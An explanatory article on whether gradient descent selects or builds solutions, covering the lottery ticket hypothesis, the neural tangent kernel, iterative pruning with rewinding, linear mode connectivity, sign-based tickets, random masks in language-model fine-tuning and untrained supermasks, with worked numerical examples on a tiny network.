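# The lottery ticket hypothesis and the neural tangent kernel: when gradient descent behaves like selecting the best initial subnetwork

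## Whether training builds a solution or chooses one

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large neural network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that reaches the same accuracy when trained alone. The neural tangent kernel, which comes from a separate line of research, describes mathematically how a network's outputs change during training. This description becomes especially simple when the network is very wide and its weights hardly move. Both ideas bear on whether gradient descent, the standard training method, builds a solution step by step or picks out one that the random starting weights already supplied.

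### A network with nine weights

A very small network is enough to show all the parts. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of three neurons, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the two inputs by two numbers of its own and adds the products. If the sum is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero, a rule that engineers call ReLU. The output adds up the three results, each multiplied by one more number:

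f(x) = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃, where hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂)

The six numbers w and the three numbers v are the network's weights. They form two layers, which is why it is called a "two-layer network". The width is the number of neurons in the hidden layer, which is three here.

Before training, a program draws all nine weights at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. Both the weights drawn and the distribution they come from are called the initialisation. Suppose the draw gives the weights in the table below, and the training data consist of a single example, in which the input (2, 1) should produce the output 1. The untrained network outputs 0.30. The loss measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. With more examples, the loss is the average over all of them.

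The gradient is a list of nine slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step subtracts from each weight its slope times a small constant, the step size. The first neuron's value is 0.7, so the slope for v₁ is 2 × (0.30 − 1) × 0.7 = −0.98. With a step size of 0.1, v₁ goes from 0.4 to 0.498. The other eight weights change at the same time by the same rule.

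| Neuron | Starting weights (in; out) | Contribution to output | Weights after one step (in; out) | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −0.3; 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.612, −0.244; 0.498 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.6; −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.340, 0.530; −0.472 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.2; 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.184, 0.242; 0.356 | 0.22 |
| Output | | 0.30 | | 0.71 |

The loss falls from 0.49 to 0.09. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times. Each step usually computes the slopes from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

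Even this one step can accurately be described as either selection or construction. It looks like selection because neurons 1 and 3, which already pushed the output the right way, now push harder, while neuron 2, which pushed it the wrong way, has dropped out. But all nine weights have new values, and the improvement came from those values, so the step also looks like construction.

Setting some weights to zero leaves a subnetwork. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which weights are kept, so a network with nine weights has 2⁹ = 512 possible masks. Applying the best of these to the starting weights raises the output from 0.30 to 0.52, so selecting among the original weights can't bring the output of this small network close to 1. A larger network has far more possible masks.

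Nine weights are also far more than one training example requires, and infinitely many settings of them give exactly 1. Such a network is overparameterised. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting puzzle. Only some of the settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, yet gradient descent often finds them, for reasons that remain in dispute. If training chooses a solution rather than building one, the explanation might lie mostly in the options it chooses from.

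### The popular picture and the 2018 claim

Many readers know the lottery ticket hypothesis as a story about selection, in a wording by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher. In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether larger networks would keep improving because they hold more tickets. He called his understanding of the hypothesis vague, and summarised it as saying that at initialisation "there is a sub-network that is already decent at the task", and that in training "that sub-network is reinforced and all other sub-networks are dampened" so that they do not interfere. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, quoted this summary in 2021 as the starting point for his own version.

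Frankle and Carbin claimed something narrower. Write θ₀ for the starting weights, m for a mask, and m ⊙ θ₀ for the starting weights with the masked ones set to zero. Train the full network from θ₀, and it reaches its lowest loss on held-back examples at step j, with test accuracy a. Now train only the subnetwork, starting from m ⊙ θ₀ and keeping the mask fixed, and it reaches its lowest loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask exists for which j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a, although the mask keeps far fewer weights than the full network has. Such a subnetwork is a winning ticket. (Frankle and Carbin looked for tickets by training the full network first and pruning its smallest weights.)

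A winning ticket in this sense only has to be easy to train, and it can be useless before training. Because the ticket is trained in isolation, the result doesn't show what the same weights do when the rest of the network is present. Frankle and Carbin also suggested that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", but they labelled this an untested conjecture, separate from the hypothesis. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* observes that people commonly use the hypothesis's name for the conjecture, and then does so itself. The distinction matters because good subnetworks could exist at initialisation without SGD ever finding them or concentrating on them, as *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explicitly notes.

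In an exchange under his question with Daniel Filan, then a PhD student in machine learning, Kokotajlo reasoned that the ticket at the start of training and the ticket at the end had to be the same, because researchers find the first by rewinding the second. Otherwise, training would have to destroy one ticket and build another in exactly the same place. Filan replied that he thought this was just what happened, because training is long and the weights in a ticket change in response to all the other weights around them.

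The nine-weight network supports Filan's point about the mechanism. The slope for v₁ depends on the error of the whole network. Deleting neuron 2 raises the starting output from 0.30 to 0.40, which shrinks the slope for v₁ from −0.98 to −0.84. The weight then takes a different step from the same starting value, and over thousands of steps such differences can add up. Filan also pointed out that the rewound ticket of the 2018 paper does not perform well before it is trained, and said that if it did, he would find the case for a single persisting ticket convincing. Kokotajlo then added a note to his post that his summary was wrong, or at least "importantly goes-beyond-the-evidence", but the summary has continued to circulate without the note.

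### Why selection is convenient to assume

The picture is appealing partly because random sampling is about the easiest kind of optimisation to analyse. Suppose a process draws n candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If a single draw scores below some mark s with probability F(s), the best of n scores below it with probability F(s)ⁿ. So if one draw in a thousand beats the mark, the best of a thousand draws beats it about 63% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on which candidates resemble each other or on the order of the draws. Gradient descent has no formula this simple, because each step starts where the last one ended.

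Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, has said that he often thinks of optimisation as drawing many points and keeping the best, or drawing until one is good enough. This way of thinking has a long history in his field. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measured the strength of an optimisation process by how unlikely a random draw would be to match or beat its outcome. If only one draw in 1,024 would do so, the process has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is two to the tenth power. A commenter objected that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems a lesser feat than finding the highest of many, even when the two summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to describe the structure of the space relative to any particular way of searching it, so his measure deliberately leaves out how a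 process reached its result.

That omission is harmless for some purposes but could decide the answer for others. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimisation as selection for high values of the true goal plus an independent error. In this model, hard optimisation is safe if very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution) and unsafe if the error is heavy-tailed. Whether the result carries over to a network trained by gradient descent depends on whether gradient descent behaves like the sampler in the model. Garrabrant suspected that sampling is a poor stand-in for most optimisation, and he proposed an experiment to find out.

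In a comment on the explainer, Wentworth wrote that a family of hypotheses treats training as "a selection process rather than a construction process". In these hypotheses, the candidates are all present at initialisation, and SGD gives some more weight and others less. He contrasted this with biological evolution, which took a very long time to build anything resembling an agent. He thought the distinction mattered mainly for the safety question of whether an unwanted candidate could be present from the start.

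### Four meanings of selection

Wentworth's family is broad. People who say that training selects may mean any of four different operations, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

Selection can mean choosing a mask, which picks out a subnetwork of the starting network and leaves its weights unchanged. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) showed in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* that this can produce an accurate network. They froze the random weights of large image classifiers, searched only for a mask, and found subnetworks that performed well. If ordinary training did the same thing, the weights that matter in a trained network would still be close to their starting values, and the rest would have shrunk towards zero. Applying a mask taken from the trained network to the starting weights would then give good accuracy without further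 training, which is the evidence Filan asked for.

A subnetwork that would do well alone also need not correspond to anything the intact network computes. In the nine-weight example, the best mask produces 0.52, but no neuron has that value until the other weights are removed. This is because, as the explainer notes, each neuron's output in the full network mixes the outputs of a vast number of overlapping subnetworks.

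A second meaning comes from the neural tangent kernel, and here the candidates are functions. Start from θ₀ and consider every possible change of the weights, Δθ, but count only its first-order effect on the output:

f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ (x; θ₀)

Each Δθ gives one function of x, and together these functions make up the tangent space. The initialisation fixes this set before training begins, and training then selects a function from it that fits the data. In Wentworth's version of the hypothesis, these functions are the tickets. The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their initial values. For the single step in the table, it predicts an output of 0.75, but the real network gives 0.71, partly because neuron 2 hit zero, which the straight-line formula cannot account for.

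If training chooses a solution from the tangent space, every weight should end near its starting value, and the hidden neurons should respond to inputs almost as they did before training. Solving one set of linear equations at θ₀ should also give nearly the same predictions on new data as thousands of steps of gradient descent.

Selection can also mean that one feature, a pattern the network computes from its input, outgrows others. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to add numbers the way a clock adds hours. These networks can solve the task by arranging the numbers in circles. Many circles are possible, and each is faintly present in the random starting weights. Training strengthens a few of them while the rest fade. Ding and colleagues found that circles that were stronger at the start were more likely to survive,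 but did not always do so.

This comes close to Kokotajlo's "reinforced" and "dampened", but only a trace of a feature is there to be reinforced, and training must develop it a great deal before it is usable. Someone who measures the candidate features at initialisation should therefore be able to forecast which ones the trained network will use, and artificially boosting one of them should change the outcome. The features themselves may change enormously during training. Selection from the tangent space rules out such change, so strong evidence for either account in a given network counts against the other.

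In the last sense, selection means drawing complete settings of all the weights at random, without using gradients, and keeping either the first that fits or the best of a fixed number. The first-that-fits version is known as guess and check. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) defines it as drawing networks independently until one has zero training loss, then returning that network. If a single draw fits with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average, which is far too many for a large network in practice, but the procedure can still be studied in theory. Alexander and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a single draw from the initial distribution restricted to the settings that fit.

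If gradient descent resembles guessing parameter settings at random until one fits the training data, a trained network should look like a typical setting that fits, and should do about as well on new data. The volume hypothesis adds that typical settings do well, because most of the volume of settings that fit the training data consists of settings that generalise. Experiments have given conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that training set size may explain the conflict, because in their small networks gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

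Best-of-n sampling leads to a different prediction, because the score it uses is usually a proxy for what someone actually wants. If gradient descent were equivalent to drawing many candidates and keeping the one with the best score, then two solutions with the same proxy score, one found by sampling and one by gradient descent, would on average be equally good by the standard that person actually cares about.

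## Finding trainable subnetworks by pruning

Engineers have long known that they can prune a trained network, setting most of its weights to zero, and lose little or no accuracy after some further training. But the remaining sparse networks were hard to train from new random weights, and ended up less accurate than the original networks. Frankle and Carbin instead reset each surviving weight to its value from before training. Most of the evidence for winning tickets comes from this procedure, now called iterative magnitude pruning.

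### Train, prune, rewind, repeat

The procedure draws random initial weights, saves a copy of them, and trains the network to completion. It then sets the 20% of trained weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, which defines the mask. It resets the remaining weights to their saved values, a step known as rewinding, and trains the pruned network to completion. It repeats these steps, removing another 20% of the remaining weights each time, until accuracy falls.

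Every round keeps 80% of what the previous round left, so a share of 0.8ⁱ remains after i rounds. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the general form: if each round cuts a share p, the share removed so far is 1 − (1 − p)ⁱ. The smallest network in the 2018 experiments has 266,000 weights, which gives these counts:

| Rounds of pruning | Share of weights left | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 266,000 |
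| 1 | 80% | 212,800 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 136,200 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 55,800 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 28,600 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 9,400 |

Frankle and Carbin report slightly larger shares, such as 3.6% instead of 3.5%, because they pruned the connections to the output at half the rate. The last row requires sixteen complete training runs, fifteen to decide what to prune and one to test the result.

A weight's size is only a crude guide to its importance. In the nine-weight network from earlier, the two smallest weights after the single training step are 0.184 and 0.242, the input weights of neuron 3. Pruning them removes neuron 3's contribution of 0.22 to the output but keeps neuron 2, which contributes nothing. After rewinding, the other seven weights produce an output of 0.18, which is further from the target of 1 than the untrained full network's output of 0.30. In practice, networks are trained for more than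 one step before pruning, but the example shows that a rewound subnetwork can start further from the target than the full network did.

### The 2018 experiments

Lenet, the network with 266,000 weights, has two hidden layers and classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Pruning improved it up to a point. With 21% of its weights left, the rewound network reached its lowest loss on held-back examples 38% earlier than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher. Its training speed and accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights were left, so about 9,500 weights were enough to match the original 266,000.

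Frankle and Carbin then moved to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and to convolutional networks, which apply the same small group of weights at every position in an image. Their networks had two, four or six convolutional layers, and the gains were larger. At best, the tickets reached their lowest loss 3.5 times as fast as the full network with two or four convolutional layers, and 2.5 times as fast with six. Test accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points at best, and stayed above the original until only about 2% of the weights remained.

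A sparse network might do well simply because its pattern of connections suits the task. To test this, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random weights for the surviving positions, three times per ticket. On Lenet, these networks learned more slowly the more heavily they were pruned, and their accuracy fell below the full network's at 21% of the weights, compared with 2.9% for tickets with their original weights. At 21%, the tickets with original weights reached their lowest loss 2.5 times as fast as those with new weights and were half a percentage point more accurate.

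The control gave less clear results on CIFAR-10. Networks with two and four convolutional layers kept their accuracy or even gained some when moderately pruned and retrained from fresh random weights, so the pattern of connections helped even without the original weights. Frankle and Carbin also confirmed another group's finding that VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, can lose up to 80% of them and still train to full accuracy from fresh random values. They argued that the original values matter only after pruning has removed most of the excess weights.

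Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did. This counts against the idea that a ticket's weights start close to their final values, and against the popular picture of a subnetwork that is already decent at the start. The result is also partly expected, because the pruning rule keeps the weights that are largest after training, and those have often moved a long way.

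### Larger networks and a later starting point

The method was less reliable on deeper networks. When Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19 with the usual step size of 0.1, the rewound subnetworks did no better than the same masks with new random weights. A step size of 0.01 restored the advantage, but the subnetworks still did slightly worse than the full network. With warm-up, which raised the step size gradually from near zero to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights.

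Winning tickets were harder to find in ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that their paper mislabels as ResNet-18. Its best tickets at a step size of 0.01 reached 89.5% accuracy, against 90.5% for the full network at 0.1. Warming up to a step size of 0.03 closed that gap, but no setting they tried produced winning tickets at 0.1. They left explaining this to future work.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, fixed the method by rewinding less far. They trained the full network for a small number of steps, k, and saved the weights. After pruning, they reset the surviving weights to these saved values instead of their initial ones, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. For ResNet-20 at its standard step size, the resulting subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy. The method also worked for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3,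 much larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

### Two copies and a straight line

To explain why a slightly later start makes such a difference, Frankle and colleagues devised a test. Take a network at step k, make two copies, and train both to the end. The copies start out identical, but they process the training images in different random orders and with different random distortions, such as flips and crops. Call the final weights W₁ and W₂, and draw a straight line between them: for each α between 0 and 1, build a network with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ and measure its error E. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends:

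barrier = maxₐ E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂)), where the maximum is over a = α

If the barrier is close to zero, the two solutions are linearly mode connected, meaning that the straight line between them stays within one region of low error. Frankle and colleagues call the network at step k stable when the barrier is below two percentage points. Once the network is stable, the randomness of training no longer affects which region it ends in.

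Only Lenet was stable at initialisation. Two copies of ResNet-20 trained from the same random weights each misclassify about 8% of the test images, but networks partway along the line between them misclassify about 90%, no better than random guessing among ten classes, so the barrier is about 82 points. Every network became stable well before the end of training, as the table shows. The last column gives the accuracy that subnetworks lost when the researchers rewound them to initialisation.

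| Network | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from | Accuracy lost with rewinding to initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | initialisation | initialisation | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 points |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 20% of training | 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3 | 16% of training | 3.5% | 2.4 points |

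These heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable, and they became stable and accurate at about the same rewinding step. The smaller step sizes and warm-up used in 2018 fit this pattern because they made subnetworks stable from initialisation. Frankle and colleagues also reran the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length training run after every copy, so that later copies had as much time to diverge as earlier ones, and the results hardly changed.

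Lenet contains a trainable subnetwork at initialisation. In the standard ResNet-20, the subnetwork that pruning picks out has no advantage at initialisation over a randomly pruned one of the same size. The advantage appears by step 500, when the network has processed 64,000 images, more than one full pass through the training set. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" because their weights no longer come from the initial random draw.

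The failure at step 0 doesn't refute the 2018 hypothesis, because the search may have missed a good mask. Some levels of pruning don't need a special mask. Random pruning can remove up to 20% of ResNet-20's weights, and more than 80% of VGG-16's, before accuracy falls below the full network's. When less than about 13% of the weights remain in ResNet-20, or 1% in VGG-16, none of the rewinding points the researchers tried gave full accuracy.

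### Changing a single weight

Changing the data order is a fairly large disturbance because it affects every step of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same images, in the same order and with the same distortions, but slightly altered one copy. Without that alteration, the copies would have stayed identical. For ResNet-20 at initialisation, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach solutions with a high barrier between them.

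The sensitivity fades quickly during training. Small alterations made 0.5% of the way through caused far smaller barriers than the same alterations made at initialisation. Halfway through training, only very large alterations, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, affected the barrier. Longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network reduced the sensitivity at initialisation, but even together they didn't remove it.

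A barrier can also arise just because two networks order their neurons differently. Swapping neurons 1 and 3 in the nine-weight network, along with their weights, doesn't change the function it computes, but the network halfway between the two versions outputs 0.285 instead of 0.30 because averaging mixes two unrelated neurons. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could. The barriers didn't shrink, and the copies also differed in how their later layers represented the same images. A better matching method might still find an alignment, but the researchers think it more likely that the copies had learned different functions.

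This result fits poorly with the idea that training reinforces one subnetwork with a clear head start. If such a subnetwork decided the outcome, a small change to one weight should rarely affect it. The result fits better with an initial network that contains many almost equally strong candidates, or no ready candidates at all. It isn't conclusive, because two solutions in separate regions may still rely on some of the same features.

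### What the mask carries back to the start

Iterative pruning computes a mask at the end of one training run and applies it near the beginning of the next, so the mask can carry information that the early weights lack. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning the smallest weights at the rewind point, before the rest of training, gives worse networks, which suggests that the mask does carry such information.

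Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared tickets with the trained, pruned networks their masks came from. They removed 95% of the weights from a small digit classifier and 80% from ResNet-50. The digit classifier's tickets started at a distance of 13.6 from the pruned network, compared with 17.5 for fresh random weights under the same mask. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. Training widened the gap, and on ResNet-50 the tickets finished at a distance of 39 from the pruned network, compared with 216 for the networks with fresh weights. Only the tickets ended up in the same region as the pruned network, with no barrier on the line between them.

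The tickets' predictions were also similar to the pruned network's. Trained ResNet-50 tickets disagreed with it on 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for networks that started from fresh weights under the same mask and 16.2% for networks pruned to the same accuracy in separate training runs. Pooling the predictions of several networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Pooling five tickets raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, while pooling five separately pruned networks raised it by more than 2. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed because they relearn the solution that produced their mask.

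Paul and colleagues explained this geometrically. A network with three weights can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each weight. A mask that fixes one weight at zero confines training to a plane, and a mask that fixes two confines it to a line. The trained network lies in a region of low error, made up of all the points that perform as well and can be reached from it in a straight line without the error rising. They propose that a round of pruning succeeds when the plane or line for the new mask still intersects this region, because training can then find a solution that performs as well with the pruned weights at zero.

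Their evidence came from three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Once pruning had removed a good share of the weights, solutions from successive rounds had no barrier between them if and only if they matched the full network. The rewound weights also had to be robust. At rewind points that worked, the researchers could move the weights as far as a round of pruning would, and training still led back to the same region. This fits the result on stability, because a mask that picks out a good sheet helps little if a small disturbance sends training elsewhere.

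The geometry also explains why pruning is done gradually, in repeated cuts. Zeroing many weights at once moves the network a long way. If error rises steeply around the solution, the sheet of networks with those weights at zero can miss the low-error region altogether. Larger cuts are possible where the surface is flatter. Retraining between cuts matters because it changes the sizes of the remaining weights, which provides new small ones to remove. Continuing to train at the low step size used at the end of a run doesn't do this, and it fails to produce good sparse networks.

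In these accounts, a ticket is special mainly because of where an earlier training run finished. The initial weights could also matter. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) traced tickets in a toy model to features that start out near their final form.

### Signs in place of original values

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that a ticket's surviving weights could take other magnitudes and still train well, provided that each kept its original sign. They also found masks that make an untrained network perform well above chance. A later experiment by Frankle and others cast doubt on whether signs are enough. They imposed the signs of a trained, pruned network on the initial weights, and the result did worse than a network that also received the trained magnitudes.

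*Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) traces the conflict to normalisation layers, which rescale the signals in a network. The magnitudes of these layers' parameters matter far more than their signs. A network given the mask and signs of a trained sparse network lost the advantage when all its magnitudes were randomised. It trained to about the same accuracy as before when the researchers kept the trained normalisation parameters and randomised only the other magnitudes.

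They then changed the original training so that the signs alone would be enough. At each pass through the network, their method blends the current normalisation parameters with their starting values in a random proportion, which prevents the other weights from relying on finely tuned normalisation. Then they drew a new random network, applied the mask, imposed the signs and trained as usual. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 built this way reached 74.7% accuracy with 27% of its weights, against 75.3% for the full network. The mask and signs from ordinary training gave 73.2%. With 14% of the weights, the new method's accuracy fell to 73.7%.

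So fresh random values, which failed in the 2018 control, can almost match the full network if each surviving weight is also given the right sign, which takes one extra bit per weight. This doesn't show that every random network already contains a ticket, because a new random weight has an even chance of having the wrong sign. The method therefore flips the signs of about half the surviving weights before training begins, which a mask can't do. The signs also come from a network that has finished training, so gradient descent had to find them first.

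### Random masks in language models

Language models allow a different test, because researchers usually start with a model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, a common way to improve a model's reasoning. They trained three small versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with about 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics and a sorting task. Before training, they picked 1% of the weights at random and allowed only those to change.

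Training only a random subset of the weights worked about as well as training all of them. Nearly all of the twenty random masks tested equalled or beat full training, although any two masks had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common. Performance held up when only roughly 0.05% of the weights were trained, but collapsed at around 0.01%. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and the masked models needed much larger step sizes and broke down more often during training.

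The word "ticket" has a different meaning here than it did in 2018, when Frankle and Carbin deleted all the weights outside the ticket. In this experiment, the other 99% of the weights stay frozen at their pretrained values and still contribute to every answer. A random 1% that can change a pretrained model's behavior may be useless by itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about sparse subnetworks of an untrained model. Adewuyi and colleagues note that random masks had failed in earlier work on image tasks, where researchers needed iterative pruning to find good masks.

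They explain their result by how little this kind of training changes the model. Each step only slightly adjusts the probabilities of different answers. For one model and task, they estimated that about 44 directions in weight space, out of 490 million, accounted for nearly all of the model's sensitivity to such adjustments. If those directions are spread across the whole network, almost any large enough set of weights can produce the required change. They also cite a 2025 study in which ordinary training of this kind changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, even though all of them were free to change. This resembles Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that training concentrates on a subset, but the identity of that subset explains very little if nearly any subset would work.

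Pretraining doesn't always make the outcome more predictable either. Kwok and colleagues repeated their small alterations while adapting BERT, an older language model, to new tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers.

### Whether the full network uses its ticket

Frankle and Carbin hoped that their discovery would reduce the computation needed for training, because engineers could find the ticket early and skip training the rest of the network. But iterative pruning needs at least one finished training run to identify the ticket. Researchers have proposed rules for choosing a mask before training, some of them based on the neural tangent kernel. According to Evci and colleagues, later work suggests that the gains from these rules come from how many weights each layer keeps and hardly depend on which ones. *Not All Explanations for Deep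 Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) judges the hypothesis to be well supported but of little direct practical use, and quotes Frankle as no longer recommending lottery tickets as a research area.

Pruning's dependence on finished runs also matters for theory, because the conjecture that SGD seeks out a ticket is about the full network, while most of the runs in iterative pruning train networks that are already partly pruned. Of the fifteen cuts that produce a 3.6% ticket on Lenet, only the first depends directly on how the full network trained, and the other fourteen are based on runs with some weights already missing.

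One-shot pruning, which trains the full network once and makes a single large cut, is closer to what the conjecture requires. Frankle and Carbin tried it on Lenet and found tickets with as few as 17.6% of the weights that learned faster than the full network. The weights that grow large in ordinary training therefore form a trainable subnetwork. But training the ticket alone in a second run can't show whether the deleted weights helped the others grow large in the first.

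Some evidence counts against the conjecture. Paul and colleagues warn that an error barrier may separate the full network's solution from the sparsest solution of equal accuracy. On ImageNet, they measured such a barrier between the first and last pruned solutions that matched the full network, although there was none between consecutive solutions. Repeated pruning and retraining had gradually moved the solution to a different part of weight space. The first and last of these networks may still classify most images alike, but the barrier makes it hard to argue that training the full network had already found the solution that the smallest ticket reaches.

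## Subnetworks that work without any weight training

Winning tickets still need training, and Zhou and colleagues tested how well they perform without it. They trained, pruned and rewound an MNIST classifier, then measured its accuracy before any retraining. An untrained network gets about 10% of the digits right, which is chance. The pruned network got nearly 40% right, although each of its weights was either zero or at its initial value. Zhou and colleagues used the term "supermask" for a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy above chance.

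"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" sums up its explanation as "masking is training". Pruning by size removes weights that end up small, and many of those had been shrinking during training. Setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. If this is right, zero should work better for the pruned weights than their initial values, and it usually did. The researchers also tried setting pruned weights to zero only if they had shrunk, and freezing the other pruned weights at their initial values. This matched the standard method after light pruning and beat it after heavy pruning.

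### Training the mask instead of the weights

A stricter rule, which kept only weights that were large after training and had the same sign as at the start, gave better masks. The masked networks reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, again with no further training.

Zhou and colleagues then froze the weights and trained the mask directly. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, drew a new random mask from these probabilities on every pass through the network, and used SGD to adjust the probabilities to reduce the loss. The results improved further with two changes: giving all the random weights in a layer the same magnitude while keeping their signs, and scaling up each layer's weights to make up for those the mask had removed. The table gives each method's best test accuracy across different amounts of pruning.

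| Network | Mask from trained weights | Learned mask | Learned mask with both changes | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

### Edge-popup

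Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random draws were limiting these results. A large network will probably never produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each frozen weight a score and uses the top-scoring k% of weights in each layer.

A small change in a score usually leaves the chosen weights the same, so the true slope of the loss with respect to the score is almost always zero. Edge-popup gets around this with an approximation called the straight-through estimator. When it computes gradients, it treats each weight as if its score multiplied it, even if the weight is currently outside the subnetwork. The update for a weight w is

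s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here s is the connection's score, α is the step size, and Z is the output of the neuron the connection comes from. I is the total input to the neuron the connection goes to, and ∂L/∂I is the rate at which the loss changes with that input.

The nine-weight network from earlier can illustrate one update. Keep all six input weights, and let the mask keep two of the three output weights. Suppose the scores start at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The subnetwork then uses neurons 2 and 3 and outputs −0.10 + 0.12 = 0.02. The target is 1, so ∂L/∂I is 2 × (0.02 − 1) = −1.96. A step size of 0.1 gives these new scores:

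| Output weight | Contribution if kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.555 |
| v₂ = −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.530 |
| v₃ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.624 |

The first weight replaces the second in the subnetwork, and the output rises to 0.40 although no weight's value has changed. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough.

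Gradient descent would change the weight by Δw = −α · (∂L/∂I) · Z, and edge-popup changes the weight's score by w · Δw. The score therefore rises exactly when gradient descent would push the weight further from zero. Edge-popup uses the same gradients as ordinary training, but only to decide whether to keep or drop each weight.

On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. When it kept half the weights of a sufficiently wide network with six convolutional layers, the untrained subnetwork matched the accuracy of the full network after ordinary training. Wider networks did better even when the number of weights kept was fixed, which suggests that having more weights to choose from helped.

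For ImageNet, the researchers kept 30% of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50. The resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights. Training the full Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. The subnetwork's accuracy depended heavily on how the weights were initialised. Weights with one magnitude per layer and random signs gave the 73.3%, while weights drawn from a bell curve gave only 68.0%. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), which searches for masks without gradients, also reports that edge-popup was noticeably less accurate than ordinary training on all its test problems.

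These subnetworks aren't especially good starting points for training. After Ramanujan and colleagues trained the ones they found in ResNet-50, those subnetworks reached 73.6% to 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size. So a subnetwork can be accurate without training and still not be a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense.

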